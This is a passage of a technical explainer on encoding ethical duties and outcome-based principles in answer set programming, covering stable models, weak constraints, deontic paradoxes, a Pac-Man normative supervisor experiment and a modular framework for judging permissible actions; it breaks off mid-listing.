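# Ethical constraints in logic-based AI planners: combining duties and outcomes with logic programming

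## What does it mean to put ethical rules into a logic-based planner?

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from an initial state to a goal. An ordinary planner accepts any sequence that reaches the goal, though it may prefer shorter ones or ones that use fewer resources. An ethical planner also has rules that forbid or require some actions regardless of what they achieve, and that rank some outcomes above others. Much of the research on such planners uses answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming in which each solution of a problem is a *stable model*, or *answer set*, of a set of rules.

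ASP is attractive because the description of the world and the ethical rules can share one program. *Answer Set Planning* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 25 years of work, explains that a programmer can make a planner respect a user's preferences by writing rules that express them and adding those rules to the planning program. Ethical rules can be added in the same way.

### States, actions and plans

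A *fluent* is a property of the world that actions can change, such as "the door is open". A *state* gives every fluent a value. An action has *preconditions*, which must hold before it can happen, and *effects*, the fluents it changes. All other fluents keep their values.

*Explaining ethical planning using ASP*, by Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, defines a planning task as a tuple ⟨V, s₀, s\*, O⟩, where V is the set of fluents, s₀ the initial state, s\* the goal and O the set of actions. The goal fixes some fluents and leaves the rest open. If the preconditions of an action a hold in a state s, then succ(s, a) is the state that results from updating s with a's effects. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from s₀ to a state in which s\* holds, where each action's preconditions hold in the state in which it is applied.

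This is *classical* planning, in which the planner knows the initial state completely and each action has exactly one result. It does not cover a robot that may or may not find a door locked.

### Rules, exceptions and stable models

A logic program is a list of rules. Here is one with three:

```
shortcut.
enter  :- shortcut, not closed.
detour :- not enter.
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The part of a rule before `:-` is its head and the part after it is its body. The top line is a *fact*, a rule with no body, and it means that there is a shortcut. The middle line means that the robot enters the shortcut if there is one and it is not closed. The last line means that the robot takes a detour if it does not enter the shortcut.

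The word `not` means *default negation*. The condition `not closed` holds when the program cannot derive `closed`, which is weaker than proving that the shortcut is open. ASP also has classical negation, which holds when a statement is proved false.

To test whether a set X of atoms is a stable model, we first delete every rule whose body contains `not a` for some a in X, then remove the `not` conditions from the remaining rules. The result, called the *reduct*, contains no negation, so we can start from its facts and apply its rules until nothing new appears. X is stable if this produces exactly X.

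Let X = {shortcut, enter}. We delete the last rule because its body contains `not enter` and `enter` is in X. We drop `not closed` from the middle rule, which leaves `enter :- shortcut`. From the fact `shortcut`, we can then derive only `enter`. These two atoms make up X, so X is stable.

The set {shortcut, closed, detour} makes all three rules true in the ordinary sense, but it is not a stable model. Its reduct drops the middle rule and turns the last into the fact `detour`, so it yields only {shortcut, detour}. No rule derives `closed`, and a stable model contains only what the rules derive. The program's only stable model is {shortcut, enter}.

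If we add a fourth line, `closed.`, the rejected set becomes the only stable model, and the new fact removes the conclusion `enter`. In classical logic, an extra premise never removes a conclusion. Logics in which it can are called *non-monotonic*, and this property drew people to logic programming for rules of conduct.

The approach has one of its roots in law. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translated a large part of the 1981 Act into an extended form of Prolog, an older logic programming language, and used default negation for its exceptions. Two papers from 2007 demonstrated the idea on stock ethical dilemmas. *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (Ganascia) presented ASP programs for a dispute between Immanuel Kant and Benjamin Constant over whether one may lie to protect a friend from a murderer. *Modelling Morality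 with Prospective Logic* (Pereira and Saptawijaya) modelled six versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes at the risk of another person's life.

*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) treats it as common understanding that ethical rules are default rules, which hold normally but give way in special cases. A logic that tolerates exceptions can therefore state "Do not lie" as a general rule and add a narrower one for the murderer at the door. Ganascia notes that philosophers disagree about whether ethical rules have exceptions, and that Kant did not allow this one. Ganascia also chose ASP because he wanted a formalism that could express both ethical systems built on prohibitions and those that judge by consequences. In his view, deontic logic, the modal logic of obligation and permission, suits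 only the first kind.

Sergot and colleagues saw early that default negation is safe only under a *closed-world assumption*, that whatever the program cannot derive is false. They observed that in law it is notoriously hard to list every provision that might bear on a case. The three-rule program has the same weakness, because the robot will drive into a closed corridor if nobody has entered the fact that it is closed.

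### The medicine robot

A planning program needs two more kinds of rule. A *choice rule* generates candidate solutions by letting the solver, the program that computes answer sets, pick which atoms to make true. A *hard constraint* is a rule with no head, and it removes every candidate in which its body holds.

Suppose a robot has to carry medicine from a hospital pharmacy to a ward. The trip takes 4 minutes through a corridor closed to robots, or 9 minutes by the permitted route through the lobby.

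```
% the world
time(0..2).
route(corridor, 4).   route(lobby, 9).
closed(corridor).
action(load).
action(go(R)) :- route(R, M).
holds(at(pharmacy), 0).

% preconditions
possible(load, T)  :- holds(at(pharmacy), T).
possible(go(R), T) :- route(R, M), holds(at(pharmacy), T).

% exactly one action per step, and only a possible one
1 { occ(A, T) : action(A) } 1 :- time(T), T < 2.
:- occ(A, T), not possible(A, T).

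% effects
holds(loaded, T+1)      :- occ(load, T).
holds(at(ward), T+1)    :- occ(go(R), T).
gone(at(pharmacy), T+1) :- occ(go(R), T).

% what nothing changes stays as it was
holds(F, T+1) :- holds(F, T), time(T+1), not gone(F, T+1).

% the goal
goal :- holds(at(ward), 2), holds(loaded, 2).
:- not goal.
```

Words that start with a capital letter are variables, and a rule with variables stands for all its instances. The atom `holds(F, T)` means that fluent F is true at time T, and `occ(A, T)` means that action A occurs at time T. The line with curly brackets is the choice rule, and the 1 on each side makes the solver choose exactly one action at each step. The persistence rule uses default negation, so a fluent stays true unless something ends it. The plan length is fixed at two steps. If no plan of that length exists, the programmer has to raise the number and run the solver again.

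Three actions over two steps give nine sequences. Six begin by driving off, after which no second action is possible. Loading twice never reaches the ward. That leaves two answer sets, one for loading and then taking the corridor and one for loading and then taking the lobby. Son and colleagues prove, for the fuller encoding on which this one is modelled, that when actions have only one result, every plan of the given length corresponds to an answer set and vice versa.

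So far `closed(corridor)` has no effect, because no other rule mentions it. One line turns it into a prohibition:

```
:- occ(go(R), T), closed(R).
```

This hard constraint removes the corridor plan, so the robot goes through the lobby and arrives after 9 minutes. If the lobby were also blocked, the program would have no answer set and the medicine would stay in the pharmacy.

The alternative is a *weak constraint*, a rule that may be broken at a stated cost. The cost has a *weight* and a priority, or *level*, written `weight@level`. To write the closure this way, delete the hard constraint and put in its place:

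```
:~ occ(go(R), T), closed(R).    [1@2, closure, R, T]
:~ occ(go(R), T), route(R, M).  [M@1, minutes, R, T]
```

Entering a closed route now costs 1 at level 2, and each minute of travel costs 1 at level 1.

| Plan | Cost at level 2 (closure) | Cost at level 1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Load, then corridor | 1 | 4 |
| Load, then lobby | 0 | 9 |

*ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (Calimeri, Faber and colleagues, 2019), the standard for the language, defines how a solver compares such costs. The solver adds up the weights at each level and compares the totals in *lexicographic order*, starting with the highest level and using a lower one only to separate solutions that tie on every level above it. The lobby plan therefore wins, 0 against 1, and its five-minute delay doesn't affect the result.

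If both costs are on level 1 instead and the closure has weight w, the corridor plan has a cost of 4 + w and the lobby plan a cost of 9. The robot takes the corridor when w is below 5 and the lobby when w is above 5, and the plans tie when w is 5. If the lobby is blocked, the robot goes through the closed corridor under the weak version, at any weight and on either level, because no other plan is left.

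The terms after the weight affect the total because Calimeri and colleagues define the cost as a sum over a *set* of tuples, so identical tuples count only once. Without `T` in the brackets, a second crossing of the closed corridor in a longer plan would add nothing to the cost. The labels `closure` and `minutes` keep the tuples for closures and travel time distinct. Without them, a closure weight of 4 on level 1 would produce the same tuple as the corridor's 4 minutes, and the total would be 4 instead of the expected 8.

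### Duties, outcomes and double effect

The two weak constraints express different kinds of ethical rule, although they look alike. The closure is a *deontic rule*, which states what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted. The line about minutes is a *consequentialist rule*, which judges an action or plan by the value of its outcome, here an earlier or later delivery. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, describe the contrast in terms of whether the Right or the Good comes first. A consequentialist must first decide which states of affairs are good, and then judges an action right to the extent that it promotes them. For a deontologist, an action can be wrong even if it produces the most good.

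Deontic rules can be hard or weak, and so can rules about outcomes. A hospital could set a hard limit on an outcome, such as no delivery later than 8 minutes. Combined with a hard closure, that limit would leave the robot with no plan. The line between the two kinds of rule is also not always sharp. When Berreby and colleagues model a professional code that forbids killing, they make an action impermissible if it *causes* a killing, so even this duty requires the program to trace consequences.

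The doctrine of double effect draws on both kinds of rule. It holds that a harm may be permissible as a proportionate side effect but not as a means or an aim. Among the formulations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* is one that Joseph Mangan published in 1949, with four conditions that must all hold:

1. The action is in itself good, or at least indifferent.
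2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The encyclopedia suggests a fifth condition, that the agent tries to keep the foreseen harm as small as possible. The standard illustration is the trolley problem. On this view, an agent may divert the trolley from five people onto a track where one person stands, because that person's death does nothing to save the five. The agent may not throw someone in front of the trolley, because the collision with that person would save the five. In either case, the good must outweigh the harm, even if the agent's intentions are good.

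Some of these conditions are much harder to program than others. A list of bad actions can handle the condition on the act itself, and arithmetic on outcomes can handle proportion. Means and intentions are harder because the robot program records what holds at each moment but not what caused it, and it contains nothing about aims beyond the goal. Berreby and colleagues add an account of causes and cover both intention and means with a single rule that forbids any action whose bad effect leads to a good one. They argue that using an event as a means amounts to intending it. That seems reasonable, but the rule would not catch someone who wanted the harm for its own sake. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that their program handles intention only implicitly.

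### Judging an action, judging a plan, finding a plan

Programs in this field do three different jobs, and a result about one of them does not carry over to the others.

The simplest approach is to judge a single action. Berreby and colleagues simulate one action per run and sort the actions into permissible and impermissible. Their test case is a doctor choosing among three experimental treatments, and they leave plans of several actions to future work. Pereira and Saptawijaya also model one decision per case, whether to intervene or to watch. Jedwabny and colleagues start from a planning task but still judge one action in one state. They permit an action if no other action possible in that state has better consequences.

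Such a test can go wrong when it is applied step by step. For example, a programmer might assign value only to arriving at the ward. When the robot is in the pharmacy, driving to the ward has better immediate consequences than loading the medicine, so the test does not permit loading, and the robot arrives empty. The test fails because it considers only immediate effects, while loading is valuable for what it makes possible later.

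Judging a finished plan avoids this and requires only a small change to the robot program. The plan itself, written as the facts `occ(load, 0).` and `occ(go(corridor), 1).`, replaces the choice rule. With the hard closure, the program has no answer set, so the plan fails. With the weak closure, it has one, with a penalty of 1 at level 2 and 4 at level 1. Checking a plan against a prohibition like this one requires only the plan and the description of the world, but checking that no better plan was available also requires searching the alternatives, much as a planner does.

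To generate a plan that meets the rules, the programmer keeps the choice rule, and the solver applies the constraints during the search. Any plan it returns then satisfies the hard constraints as written. But the solver may return no plan, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the robot should then stay where it is, call a nurse, or break a rule.

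## How are duties and prohibitions written as logic programs?

The ban on the closed corridor took one line because it had no exceptions and no other duty competed with it. Most codes of conduct are more complicated: duties conflict, they have exceptions, and breaking one duty can create another. Deontic logicians have collected short puzzles about such cases since the 1950s, and people who encode duties in ASP now use those puzzles as tests.

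### Standard deontic logic and where it fails

*Standard deontic logic* (SDL), which goes back to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, adds an operator O to propositional logic. Oφ means that φ is obligatory. φ is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory (O¬φ), and permitted if its opposite is not obligatory (¬O¬φ). Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, list three principles that turn propositional logic into SDL:

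1. If φ is a theorem, then Oφ is a theorem.
2. O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ).
3. Oφ → ¬O¬φ.

In the possible-worlds semantics, each world has a set of ideal worlds, and Oφ is true at a world if φ is true in all of its ideal worlds. The third principle requires every world to have at least one ideal world, so nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. The first two principles together yield an *inheritance rule*: if φ → ψ is a theorem, then so is Oφ → Oψ.

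The inheritance rule often gives sensible results. If you have a duty to eat the whole meal, you have a duty to eat the soup. But the rule also produces Ross's paradox. If you ought to mail a letter, then you ought to mail it or burn it, because mailing it implies mailing it or burning it. You can satisfy that second obligation by burning the letter.

In Plato's dilemma, you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, but your child suddenly needs to go to hospital and you can't do both. SDL combines the two duties into a duty to do both, which amounts to a duty to bring about a contradiction. A contradiction implies every statement, so by the inheritance rule everything becomes obligatory, including leaving the child at home. By common sense, the hospital comes first, but SDL cannot rank duties.

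The fence scenario, which comes from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, has three rules for a cottage:

- There must be no fence.
- If there is a fence, it must be a white fence.
- If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

The rule about white fences is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, one that arises from breaking another obligation. If an inland cottage has a fence, the owner has a duty to have a white fence. Having a white fence implies having a fence, so by the inheritance rule the owner has a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban. At a seaside cottage, the ban and the permission contradict each other directly, because SDL cannot treat the permission as an exception.

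Even simple conditional duties are hard to formalize. In *Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints*, the thesis behind the 2023 paper, Hatschka (2022) examines the two obvious ways to write "if p, you must do m". The first, O(p → m), follows for any m if p is forbidden, so a ban on illegal parking would imply that anyone who parks illegally must commit murder. The second, p → Om, is true for any m whenever p is false.

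### A program that guesses which duties hold

Hatschka and colleagues add nothing to the language of ASP. (The policy language AOPL, by contrast, has its own syntax for permissions and obligations.) They start from a *common core* of eleven rules, which they reuse for every problem. Here it is in the notation of the robot program:

```
% guesses
obl(X)  | -obl(X)  :- act(X).
forb(X) | -forb(X) :- act(X).
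do(X)   | -do(X)   :- act(X).

% links between the guesses
-possible(X) :- -do(X), act(X).
happens(X)   :- do(X).
:- obl(X), forb(X).
:- obl(X), -possible(X).
:- do(X), -possible(X).
:- forb(X), do(X).

% no duties without a reason
:~ obl(X).   [1@1, obl, X]
:~ forb(X).  [1@1, forb, X]
```

The minus sign is classical negation and the vertical bar means "or". For every action X that the programmer lists with `act(X)`, the solver guesses whether X is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. The hard constraints leave four of the eight possible combinations for each action: it is obligatory and the agent does it, it is forbidden and the agent doesn't do it, or it is neither and the agent either does it or doesn't.

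So far the program contains no duties. The programmer creates one by penalising its absence:

```
act(mail).   act(burn).
:~ -obl(mail).  [1@2, mail]
```

An answer set in which mailing the letter is not obligatory now incurs a penalty of 1 at level 2. Making it obligatory incurs a penalty of 1 at level 1, which has lower priority, so the solver makes it obligatory. The level-1 penalties stop the solver from adding duties that were not specified.

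This program has two best answer sets. In both, mailing the letter is obligatory and burning it is not. They differ only in whether the agent also burns the letter, and the constraint `:- do(mail), do(burn).` removes the set in which the agent does both. Ross's paradox cannot arise because `obl` applies to the names of actions, not to formulas, and the core has no inheritance rule. This also blocks sensible inferences, so if eating the meal includes eating the soup, the programmer has to write that down.

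Hatschka and colleagues worked through twelve puzzles of this kind and sorted the duties in them into six types. The table leaves out the weights and levels.

| Type | Example | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Mail the letter | `:~ -obl(mail).` |
| Conditional | Wear a suit if the event is formal | `:~ -obl(suit), formal.` |
| Disjunction | Bring salad or dessert | `:~ -obl(salad), -obl(dessert).` |
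| Conjunction | Carry licence and registration, since one is useless without the other | `:~ not papers.` `papers :- obl(licence), obl(registration).` |
| With an exception | Don't eat with your fingers, except asparagus | `:~ -forb(fingers), not asparagus.` |
| Contrary-to-duty | If you miss the meeting, tell your boss | `:~ -do(meeting), -obl(tell_boss).` |

Without the helper atom `papers`, a conjunction of n actions would need 2ⁿ − 1 weak constraints, one for each way of leaving out at least one action.

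The fence scenario combines the last two types:

```
act(fence).   act(white_fence).
:~ -forb(fence), not sea.                  [1@2, ban]
:~ do(fence), -obl(white_fence), not sea.  [1@2, white]
```

If we add the fact `do(fence).`, the fence cannot be forbidden, because the core never lets an agent do a forbidden thing. The program therefore incurs a penalty of 1 at level 2 for the ban, but it avoids another penalty of 1 by making a white fence obligatory. If we also add `sea.`, neither weak constraint applies, and the owner may choose any colour. Both lines need the condition `not sea`. Without it in the second, a seaside owner would have to put up a white fence to make amends, even though no ban had been breached.

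The listing in Hatschka's thesis also lacks a rule connecting `white_fence` to `fence`. For an inland cottage with no fence yet, the program therefore has two best answer sets, and in one of them the owner obeys the ban on fences yet puts up a white fence. Adding the rule `do(fence) :- do(white_fence).` fixes this. Hatschka includes the same kind of rule in another puzzle, where killing someone gently implies killing them.

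### From preferences to levels

When duties conflict, the programmer has to decide which matters more. Hatschka and colleagues ask only for comparisons between pairs of duties and compute the levels from those. They draw a graph, which must not contain a cycle, with an arrow from each duty to every duty it outranks. Duties with no outgoing arrows outrank nothing, so they go on level 2, just above the core's own penalties. They then delete these duties, put the ones that now have no outgoing arrows on level 3, and repeat until none are left.

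Hatschka tried this on an invented drivers' code of eight duties. Making way for an ambulance outranks both stopping at a red light and giving first aid. Those two duties both outrank keeping traffic moving, and giving first aid also outranks driving to the police to report damage. This puts keeping traffic moving and reporting damage on level 2, stopping at a red light and giving first aid on level 3, and making way for an ambulance on level 4. In a test case with an injured person and an approaching ambulance, the program's solution was for the driver to make way and leave first aid to the ambulance crew.

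Assigning levels also ranks duties that nobody compared. Red lights now outrank damage reports, for example, which does no harm until the two duties conflict in a situation nobody foresaw. Levels also prevent breaches of minor duties from adding up to outweigh a breach of a major one, because one breach on level 3 is worse than any number on level 2. Where several minor duties together should balance a major one, Hatschka and colleagues put them all on the same level and use weights, so that three minor duties of weight 1, for example, balance a major duty of weight 3.

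Plato's dilemma needs two levels above the core:

```
act(meet).   act(help).
happens(emergency).
:- do(help), do(meet).
:~ -obl(help), happens(emergency).  [1@3, help]
:~ -obl(meet).                      [1@2, meet]
```

The core allows four combinations for each action, which makes sixteen for the two. The hard constraint removes the four in which the agent both helps and meets the friend, leaving twelve. Because the agent performs any obligatory action, helping and dinner cannot both be obligatory. Helping is obligatory in two of the twelve candidates, dinner in another two, and neither in the remaining eight.

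| Candidate | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping obligatory, dinner neither obligatory nor forbidden | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Helping obligatory, dinner forbidden | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Dinner obligatory, helping neither obligatory nor forbidden | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dinner obligatory, helping forbidden | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither obligatory (eight candidates) | 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |

Only the top two rows remain after level 3, and they tie on level 2. The second loses on level 1 because it contains a prohibition that no rule requires, so the agent takes the child to hospital.

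If both duties had equal weight on the same level, the program would return two best answer sets, one for each choice. Hatschka considers this useful because another part of the system can then choose between the ethically equal options.

### Where the broken promise goes

In the winning answer set, meeting the friend is not obligatory, and the promise appears only as a penalty of 1 at level 2. In general, if the agent doesn't do X, then X counts as impossible under the core, and an impossible action cannot be obligatory. So `obl(X)` can hold in an answer set only if the agent does X. Hatschka explains that the program counts an action as obligatory only when taking it is the best way to act under all the rules together.

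This can make an answer set misleading. In the puzzle about gentle killing, the rules forbid killing but require anyone who does kill to do it gently. When the program is given the fact that Smith kills Jones, it correctly makes gentle killing obligatory. But the same answer set contains `-forb(kill)`, which, read literally, means that killing is not forbidden.

A duty cancelled by an exception adds nothing to the total penalty, while a broken duty adds at least 1. The total doesn't identify which duty the agent broke, so a programmer who wants a record has to add a rule such as `broken(meet) :- -do(meet).` Contrary-to-duty rules still work, because they depend on what the agent did and not on whether `obl` holds. For example, a rule that anyone who misses the dinner must phone to apologise would have `-do(meet)` as a condition.

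### A test on Pac-Man

To test the encoding on more than puzzles, Hatschka and colleagues used the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating a large pellet lets Pac-Man eat the ghosts too, for points. The player was a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which moves score the most points. One set of rules forbids "vegan" Pac-Man from eating either of the two ghosts. The other lets "vegetarian" Pac-Man eat the orange ghost but not the blue one.

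*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced a supervisor for such an agent. Before each move, the supervisor works out which moves comply with the rules, and the agent picks the one it rates highest. If no move complies, the agent takes one of the least bad. The supervisor used *defeasible deontic logic*, in which rules normally hold but other rules can override them. Hatschka and colleagues kept the game and the agent but replaced the logic with an ASP program. They trained the agent on 250 games and evaluated it on 1,000, all from the same starting position.

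| | Vegan, defeasible logic | Vegan, ASP | Vegetarian, defeasible logic | Vegetarian, ASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 90.7% | 91.2% | 94.0% | 90.6% |
| Blue ghosts eaten per game | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Orange ghosts eaten per game | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.790 | 0.788 |
| Average time | 10.1 s | 6.7 s | 9.8 s | 6.5 s |

The older supervisor took about 50% longer than the ASP version under both sets of rules. Under the vegetarian rules, the ASP version let Pac-Man eat one blue ghost in 1,000 games, while the older supervisor let him eat ten. The half-point lead in vegan wins could easily be due to chance.

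The ASP agent's win rate in the vegetarian games was 3.4 points lower, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance over 1,000 games. Hatschka and colleagues think the reason is that their Pac-Man will lose a game to avoid eating a forbidden ghost. Faced with a harmless blue ghost and an orange one that can still kill it, it runs into the orange one. The ASP program encodes the duty but not the value of winning, so the agent tries to win using only the moves that the program permits.

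The comparison also depends on how the rule is translated and implemented, as well as on the two logics. "Don't eat the blue ghost" has to be translated into a rule about moves. Hatschka's version forbids moving towards a vulnerable ghost within two squares, or standing still next to one, and it takes 32 weak constraints for a single ghost. A different translation could change the results in either logic. In the version Hatschka ran, the arithmetic failed in the software that linked the solver to the game, so the game code measured the distances and passed the results to the solver, which left part of the rule outside the logic program. Pac-Man still sometimes ate a ghost, for example when both reached a large pellet at the same moment.

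A third set of rules tested exceptions and follow-up duties. Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless it has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating any ghost. With these rules, the agent won 89.9% of its games and ate 0.002 blue and 0.043 orange ghosts per game. The games took about the same time as before. This set had no defeasible-logic version for comparison. The core does not represent time, so once Pac-Man had eaten a ghost, the supervisor had to carry that fact from each move to the next. A planner that chooses a whole sequence of actions would need a time step in every `obl`, `forb` and `do`.

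The evidence so far comes from one small maze, twelve puzzles and an invented traffic code. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that intricate codes can lead to large programs, and that duties to maintain a condition fit the encoding badly. For example, an agent that must keep a child dry may have to act before it rains to stop the child from going outside, as well as avoid pouring water on the child. For such duties, they suggest combining ASP with temporal logic. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) describes a later method that penalises violations during the agent's training and covers some duties that extend over time.

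### Other ways to write the same duties

Hatschka and colleagues note another limit, which is that every duty in their encoding is comparable with every other. Kowalski and Satoh (2018), in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, avoid this by treating an obligation as a choice. "Wear a helmet when you ride a motorcycle" becomes "if you ride, wear a helmet or risk something worse". In general, a duty to do p becomes the goal p ∨ s, where s is a less than ideal situation, together with a preference for p over s.

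Duties and prohibitions can be written in *abductive logic programming*, where the solver may add assumptions to a program to satisfy its goals. A problem has four parts ⟨P, G, A, <⟩: a logic program P, a set of goals G, a set of possible assumptions A, which includes the agent's actions, and an ordering < of the resulting models. The solver must find a set of assumptions Δ from A such that P ∪ Δ makes all the goals true and no other set that does so gives a better model. An action is obligatory if it is true in all the best models.

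The ordering may be partial, so it can leave some models unranked. Kowalski and Satoh discuss Sartre's dilemma, in which a young man in occupied France must choose between joining the Resistance and staying with his elderly mother. Their ordering can leave the two options incomparable, whereas an ASP program with equal weights makes them tie. If joining the Resistance would also let him keep a minor promise, the tie would break and the ASP program would select joining, but under a partial ordering the options could remain incomparable.

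In this approach a broken duty is also visible in the model, because s is true there. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, repeat an old objection to an earlier theory of this kind, that some duties, such as kindness to strangers, carry no sanction. The objection is weaker here because s need not be a punishment. A more practical difficulty is that the ordering is separate from the logic program, and Hatschka and colleagues point out that Kowalski and Satoh give no systematic way to define it. Kowalski and Satoh consider the separation an advantage, because an agent short of time can satisfy its goals without searching for the best way to do so.

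Defeasible deontic logic ranks rules in pairs. For Plato's dilemma, a programmer writes both duties as defeasible rules and declares that the hospital rule overrides the dinner rule. This doesn't rank either rule against any other, so the problem of the red light and the damage report doesn't arise. The logic also has *defeaters*, rules that block a conclusion without establishing its opposite. *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic* (Governatori, 2024) implements the logic as a meta-program, an ASP program that takes the rules of another logic as its data, and measures its performance on a set of benchmarks. An ASP user can therefore have pairwise priorities without converting them into levels. The logic derives the duties that hold in a given situation, but another component must choose the action. In the Pac-Man test, the learning agent did this.

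*Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation* (Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, 2023) keeps broken duties in the answer set. It weakens SDL's third principle so that an action may be both obligatory and forbidden once the agent has broken one of the two rules by doing it or refraining. The logic distinguishes true dilemmas from contrary-to-duty cases, and explicit permission from the absence of a ban. Hatschka's core cannot make the second distinction because it has no atom for permission. Every theory in the logic translates into ASP, and Cabalar and Moar used this to build the tool deolingo.

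Gupta and colleagues use no weights. They write an obligation to do p as the hard constraint `:- not p.`, which removes every solution without p, and add a condition that disables the constraint when someone breaks the duty. Their main example is Chisholm's paradox, in which Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them.

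```
-go :- not go, not -go.
:- go, not tell.
:- -go, not -tell.
```

The top line removes every solution in which neither `go` nor `-go` has support from elsewhere. If we add the fact that Jones doesn't go, the only solution is that he doesn't tell them either. This is the right answer, and SDL cannot give it without contradiction.

With this encoding, though, a planner that chooses its own actions can escape a duty by breaking it. Gupta and colleagues report that if Jones's actions are left open, the program has two solutions, one in which he goes and tells, and one in which he does neither. It doesn't rank the first above the second. The duty to go no longer applies if he stays at home. In Hatschka's encoding of the same puzzle, the only best answer set has Jones going and telling.

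Their longer example avoids the problem by requiring an excuse. Jones has borrowed a friend's car and must return it by noon with the battery properly charged. Illness excuses a late return, and lack of money excuses a low battery. When Jones falls ill at 8:00 and returns the car at 14:00, the solver accepts this and prints a justification that traces the missed deadline to the illness, whereas Hatschka's programs produce only a cost. The excuses work because the programmer supplies them as facts. If the planner could choose them, the problem would return.

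## How does a program move from good outcomes to right actions?

The duties in Hatschka's encoding attach to named actions, so the programmer has to know beforehand which actions are wrong. Berreby and colleagues' 2017 program instead works out what each action leads to, rates the results as good or bad, and then decides which actions are permissible.

They were reacting to programs that have the ethical verdict written into them. Their example is the trolley program by Pereira and Saptawijaya, where separate rules state which actions end in an intentional killing. The program doesn't infer this from what happens on the track, so each new dilemma needs a new program, and ethical theories can't be compared on a common set of facts.

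### Four models in a chain

The framework has four parts, each of which is a logic program.

| Model | Takes in | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent's action, the initial state, and the preconditions and effects of every event | Which events occur and which fluents hold at each moment |
| Causal | That record, with the same preconditions and effects | Which events are consequences of which |
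| The Good | The values or rights that matter, their weights, and how events bear on them | Which events are good or bad, and by how much |
| The Right | The causal links, the ratings of events, and any prohibitions or aims | Which actions are permissible |

The action model distinguishes actions, which the agent chooses, from *automatic events*, which occur as soon as their preconditions hold. If a doctor gives a patient a drug, the direct effect may be a bad reaction, which then triggers the patient's death as an automatic event. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the same group, explains why the intermediate step matters. If a program lists a death as a direct effect of pulling the trolley's lever, pulling the lever becomes bad in itself, much like shooting someone.

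The program simulates each candidate action separately, starting from the same initial state. Because all the simulations are in one program, a rule can compare one action with another.

The action and causal models contain no ethics, so a programmer can replace the account of the Good without changing them. A pure prohibition doesn't need a model of the Good. Dividing the program this way also saves time. *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d'évaluation d'actions selon différents principes éthiques*, a French journal version by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), reports that a medical dilemma took 14 seconds as a single program and 1.8 seconds in stages. In stages, the solver can ignore events that never occurred when it applies the later rules.

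### Rating events

The 2017 framework offers two ways to define the Good. One is based on values, so that an event is good if it displays a value such as helpfulness, bad if it displays the opposite, and neutral otherwise.

If the Good rests on rights, no event that involves people is neutral. In this slightly rearranged version of the rules, X is the number of people involved and M is the right:

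```
violates(E, M) :- right(M), effect(E, neg(M)).
bad(E, X, M)   :- violates(E, M), effect(E, involves(X)).
good(E, X, M)  :- right(M), effect(E, involves(X)), not violates(E, M).
```

An event that negates a right is bad, and default negation makes every other event that involves people good. Berreby and colleagues take this idea from what the philosopher Robert Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimise violations of rights.

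The program scores each good or bad aspect of an event by multiplying three numbers: how many people the event affects, the weight of the group they belong to, and the weight of the value or right involved. The weight of the event is the sum of these products for its good aspects minus the sum for its bad ones. Suppose an event affects five children, whose group has a weight of 2. If the event displays a value of weight 3, that adds 5 × 2 × 3 = 30. If it also offends against a value of weight 1, that subtracts 5 × 2 × 1 = 10, so the event's weight is 20. The weight of an action is the sum of the weights of its consequences.

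The programmer has to choose all these weights. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that this is not trivial and present their formula as one of many possible methods.

### Principles as rules

Each principle of the Right is a short set of rules for when an action is impermissible (`imp`). The versions below leave out the arguments for simulations and times. `cons(A, E)` means that E is a consequence of A.

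```
% Act utilitarianism: another action has a greater total weight.
imp(actUti, A1) :- weightAct(A1, N1), weightAct(A2, N2), N1 < N2.

% The least bad consequence principle makes an action impermissible if its
% worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of another action.
imp(leastBad, A1) :- worst(A1, E1), worst(A2, E2),
                     worse(E1, E2), A1 != A2.

% Benefits against costs: it does more harm than good.
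imp(benCosts, A) :- weightAct(A, N), N < 0.

% Code of conduct: it causes a killing.
imp(conduct, A) :- cons(A, kill(N, G)).

% Under the Kantian rule, an action is impermissible if it causes an event
% that involves people and is not an aim of the action.
imp(kant, A) :- cons(A, E), effect(E, involves(X)), not aim(A, E).

% The doctrine of double effect rules out an action if it is bad in
% itself, if one of its bad consequences leads to a good one, or if
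% it does more harm than good.
imp(dde, A) :- bad(A).
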